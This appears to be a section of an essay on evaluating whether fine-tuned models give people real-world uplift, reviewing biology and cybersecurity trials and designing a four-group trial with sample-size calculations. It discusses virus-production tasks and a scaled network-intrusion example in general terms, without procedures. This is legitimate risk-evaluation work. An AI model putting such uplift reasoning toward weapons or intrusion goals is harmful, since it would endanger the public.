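| The model against its data's authors | Does the model outperform the people who wrote its data? | How much other people gain from using it |
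| The fine-tuned model against an unmodified one with the dataset in its prompt | Does training add anything that reading does not? | How much a person could learn from the dataset without a model |
| Facts kept out of training | Did the model already know facts that the data doesn't contain? | Whether it has a practical skill, or whether facts it fails to give are really absent |
| Control tasks with arbitrary labels | How much of the score could come from memorization? | Where the rest of the score comes from |

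## Whether the added capability reaches the people who use the model

When evaluators test a fine-tuned model, they ask it clear questions and grade its answers. A person using the model for a task has to think of the right questions, tell good answers from bad ones, and act on the good ones. A model can therefore show abilities on a test that go far beyond its training data and still give its user little help.

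Suppose a beginner asks the locksmith's model a usable question half the time and correctly carries out half of the good advice it gives. If fine-tuning raises the model's test accuracy from 60% to 90%, the beginner's success rate rises from 15% (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5) to 22.5%, a gain of 7.5 points compared with 30 points on the test.

The locksmith is in the opposite position. The model may know nothing that the locksmith doesn't, but it can answer 1,000 customers at once.

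### Novices in a laboratory

The largest public trial of novices doing this kind of laboratory work found no clear benefit from AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that model the work of producing a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, but no instructions.

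The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). With so few successes, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The models may have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group finished about six days sooner. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the team tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a small loss, no change or more than a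 doubling.

Participants' records suggest why they didn't benefit more from the models' abilities. The models gave them usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For assembling DNA, participants needed the models to analyse sequences and recommend specific materials, and the models often got these wrong. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Fine-tuning might correct the wrong answers, but it wouldn't teach users to ask better questions or give them a demonstration to watch.

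*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a more promising result from a smaller trial, in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory had three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a split at least this favourable to it would occur by chance about 26% of the time. The results after a second attempt are unclear because the paper reports three successes in the internet group but describes only two.

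### Novices at a computer

Models helped novices much more when the whole task was on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several mid-2025 models raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the accuracies is about 3.4.

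On a test about human pathogens, novices with models scored 41.3%, compared with 10.4% for novices with only the internet and 31.0% for experts, who could look things up but couldn't use AI.

Even here, much of the models' ability didn't reach the users. On a molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49.2%, but novices using models scored 25.3%. Most of the novices tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Zhang and colleagues suggest some novices trusted the models too little.

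In one task that bears directly on the objection, both groups received the published paper on which the task was based. The internet group scored 58.2% and the model group 53.4%, a difference well within chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models gave no advantage because nobody had to search for the key source. This task was the closest any of these trials came to a dataset-only baseline for people, and its result favours the view that someone who already has the right document gains little from a model. But only about 15 people did the task, and the instructions accidentally left out a required part.

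None of these trials gave anyone a model fine-tuned on the task, and none had a group that worked from a dataset alone. This seems normal for the field. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed people who had run 16 trials of how AI affects human performance. Fifteen were randomized trials that compared people with access to a model against a control group.

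The trials also go out of date quickly. On the human-pathogen test, the models in Zhang and colleagues' study averaged 41.1% on their own. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about an open-weight model from the company Reflection, gives scores between 48.3% and 61% for 13 open-weight models. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different selections of questions. But novices can now download better models than many of those in the trials, and nobody has repeated the laboratory trial with these better models.

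### When labour is the bottleneck

An expert who wrote the training data can gain from the finished model by working faster. The gain depends on how much of the job the model can do. If *f* is the share of working time that the model speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

Suppose the model does its share of an expert's work ten times as fast as the expert would. The expert then finishes a job that is 90% computer work, such as breaking into a network, 5.3 times as fast. In a laboratory project where reading and planning take only 10% of the time, the expert finishes 1.1 times as fast.

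Software can also run in many copies. Suppose a security expert can test five networks a week and finds a way into four of them. A model trained on the expert's notes succeeds only 20% of the time, but 100 copies can each test five networks a week, which gives 100 successes. The model would score far below the expert on a test of skill, but it would let the expert get into 25 times as many networks. The advantage shrinks if the expert has to check the model's work. If each network takes an hour to check, the expert can cover 40 networks in a 40-hour week, which gives eight successes.

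Most measurements of people using AI for security work come from defenders and students. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) tested an AI agent built to help administrators manage the rules for who can log in to a company's systems. Administrators with the agent worked faster, and their accuracy was 48% higher on average. Accuracy more than tripled on a task that required them to spot missing rules across the whole system. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one IT professional who was new to hacking competitions and found that AI helped with strategy and confidence, but a study of one person can't show how large the effect is. No published trial appears to have measured how much time a fine-tuned model saves an expert attacker.

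Experts may gain knowledge as well as time. SecureBio reports that a score of 31% on the human-pathogen questions is above the median for expert biologists answering questions chosen to match their own fields, and Beam scored 61%. A biologist who writes training data on one narrow subject could therefore learn a good deal about neighbouring subjects from the finished model. Most of that knowledge would have been in the model before fine-tuning.

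Expertise also helps people use a model. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can ask precise questions and notice wrong answers, which novices often can't. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices for the same reason. The objection assumes that the model adds less the more a data author knows, but the reverse may be true between complete novices and people with that basic training.

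### When hands-on skill is the bottleneck

Zhang and colleagues count specialized expertise and tacit knowledge, which is knowledge that is hard to write down, among the most important historical barriers to biological weapons. They cite *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a 2014 book by Ouagrham-Gormley on the role of expertise and organization in weapons development.

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, separates three kinds of tacit knowledge that an AI assistant might affect differently:

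| Kind | Example | Could an expert put it into training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Somatic | The muscle memory for using a pipette | No |
| Weak | An undocumented adjustment to a procedure | Yes, if the expert thinks to mention it |
| Communal | Know-how spread across people in several fields | Only if several experts contribute |

The last column applies his categories to the question of data authors. Somatic skill never enters the dataset, so the model can't pass it on, however well it scores on written questions. Experts who have the skill don't need the model for it and novices can't get it from the model, so neither group gains, though not for the reason the objection gives. A model could, however, collect weak and communal knowledge from people who have it and pass it on to people who don't.

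Researchers disagree about how much hands-on skill matters. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that it remains a substantial barrier, but also describes an analysis whose authors consider the barrier overstated. They argue that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through a demanding piece of virology. A novice could still fail even with accurate guidance.

Hong and colleagues' trial gives the critics some support. The team had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the novices who had only the internet succeeded. Far fewer than expected assembled the DNA, which also depends on choosing the right sequences and materials. So the hardest step for a novice may be one that correct written knowledge could help with.

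Robots may also do some of the manual work. The same review describes three laboratory tests in which a robot correctly assembled DNA by following scripts that an OpenAI model had written. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) defends testing models on written knowledge by arguing that laboratory automation and outsourcing may remove today's physical bottlenecks. As users become able to hand more of the work to a robot or a contractor, the laboratory comes closer to the case where labour is the bottleneck.

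### A trial that would test the objection

A direct test would randomly assign novices to four groups and give all of them the same task:

1. Ordinary resources, such as the internet without AI.
2. The same resources and the training dataset, with a search tool if it is too long to read.
3. The same resources and the unmodified model.
4. The same resources and the fine-tuned model.

As in the earlier example of a 100-point test, the last group's lead over the second and third matters more than its lead over the first, because many users could get the dataset or the unmodified model anyway.

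| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The fine-tuned model helps no more than the dataset | Anyone who has the data can do as well by reading it, as the objection predicts |
| The fine-tuned model helps no more than the unmodified one | Fine-tuning adds nothing for users, whatever it does to the model's score |
| The fine-tuned model helps more than either | Users gain something that neither the data nor the original model gives them |
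| All four groups do equally well | None of the added capability reaches the users |

A fifth group with both the dataset and the unmodified model would show whether users need fine-tuning at all.

The task should be a harmless stand-in, because nobody should give hundreds of strangers a model trained for harm. The unmodified model should also be unable to do it. Otherwise the trial would test only elicitation, where the objection is already weak. Romero-Severson and colleagues add that few people in the control group should be able to finish the task, since a trial can't detect an improvement if nearly everyone succeeds without help. They also recommend dividing the task into parts people can attempt separately, so that an early failure doesn't hide what they could have done later.

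Open-weight models make it easier to use one fixed model throughout a trial, because a downloaded model stays the same until someone changes it. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants gained access to two new models partway through, because the companies released them that summer. Keeping the control group from using AI is harder, now that so many everyday tools include it.

### How many people it would take

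A common formula gives the number of people needed in each group to tell two completion rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, apart:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people per group, to distinguish 10% from 5%. It gives about 85 per group to distinguish 45% from 25%, and a slightly more cautious version gives just under 90.

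The false-alarm rate may be too lenient. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends 0.5% for new claims about cause and effect, which would increase the required sample sizes by about 70%.

| Completion rates to tell apart | People per group | All four groups | Per group at the stricter 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 1,720 | 730 |
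| 25% and 45% | 90 | 360 | 150 |
| 55.3% and 68.8%, as in Hong and colleagues' cell-growing task | 200 | 800 | 340 |

Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people per group because they expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core sequence. The actual completion rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A four-group trial able to distinguish a 5% completion rate from a 10% rate would need 11 times as many people as this one, each working in a laboratory for up to 156 hours. The 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000.

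Finding no difference is also weak evidence unless the groups are large. If 5% of people complete the task in both the dataset group and the fine-tuned group, and each group has 76 people, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The fine-tuned model could have more than doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it. With 430 people per group, the margin falls to about 3 points.

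Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that trials like these shouldn't aim for statistical significance, because people vary too much and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail where each person gets stuck and how the AI helps. Such records can explain how a model helps people, but they can't show whether a fine-tuned model helps more than its dataset, because that requires measuring the size of an effect. A written or computer-based task would be a more realistic start, since it takes hours instead of weeks and models seem to have larger effects there.

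A trial with experts needs a different design, because few are available and most would complete the task anyway. Each expert could do some tasks with the fine-tuned model and similar ones without it, as ten of Zhang and colleagues' novices did with ordinary models. Comparing each expert's results with and without the model removes much of the variation between people, so the trial needs fewer of them. The trial should record hours worked and tasks finished as well as accuracy. It could also run the model alone on the same tasks, as *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) did with autonomous agents during a live hacking contest. If the people who wrote the training data took part, the trial would directly measure how much the model helps them, an amount assumed to be zero in the objection.
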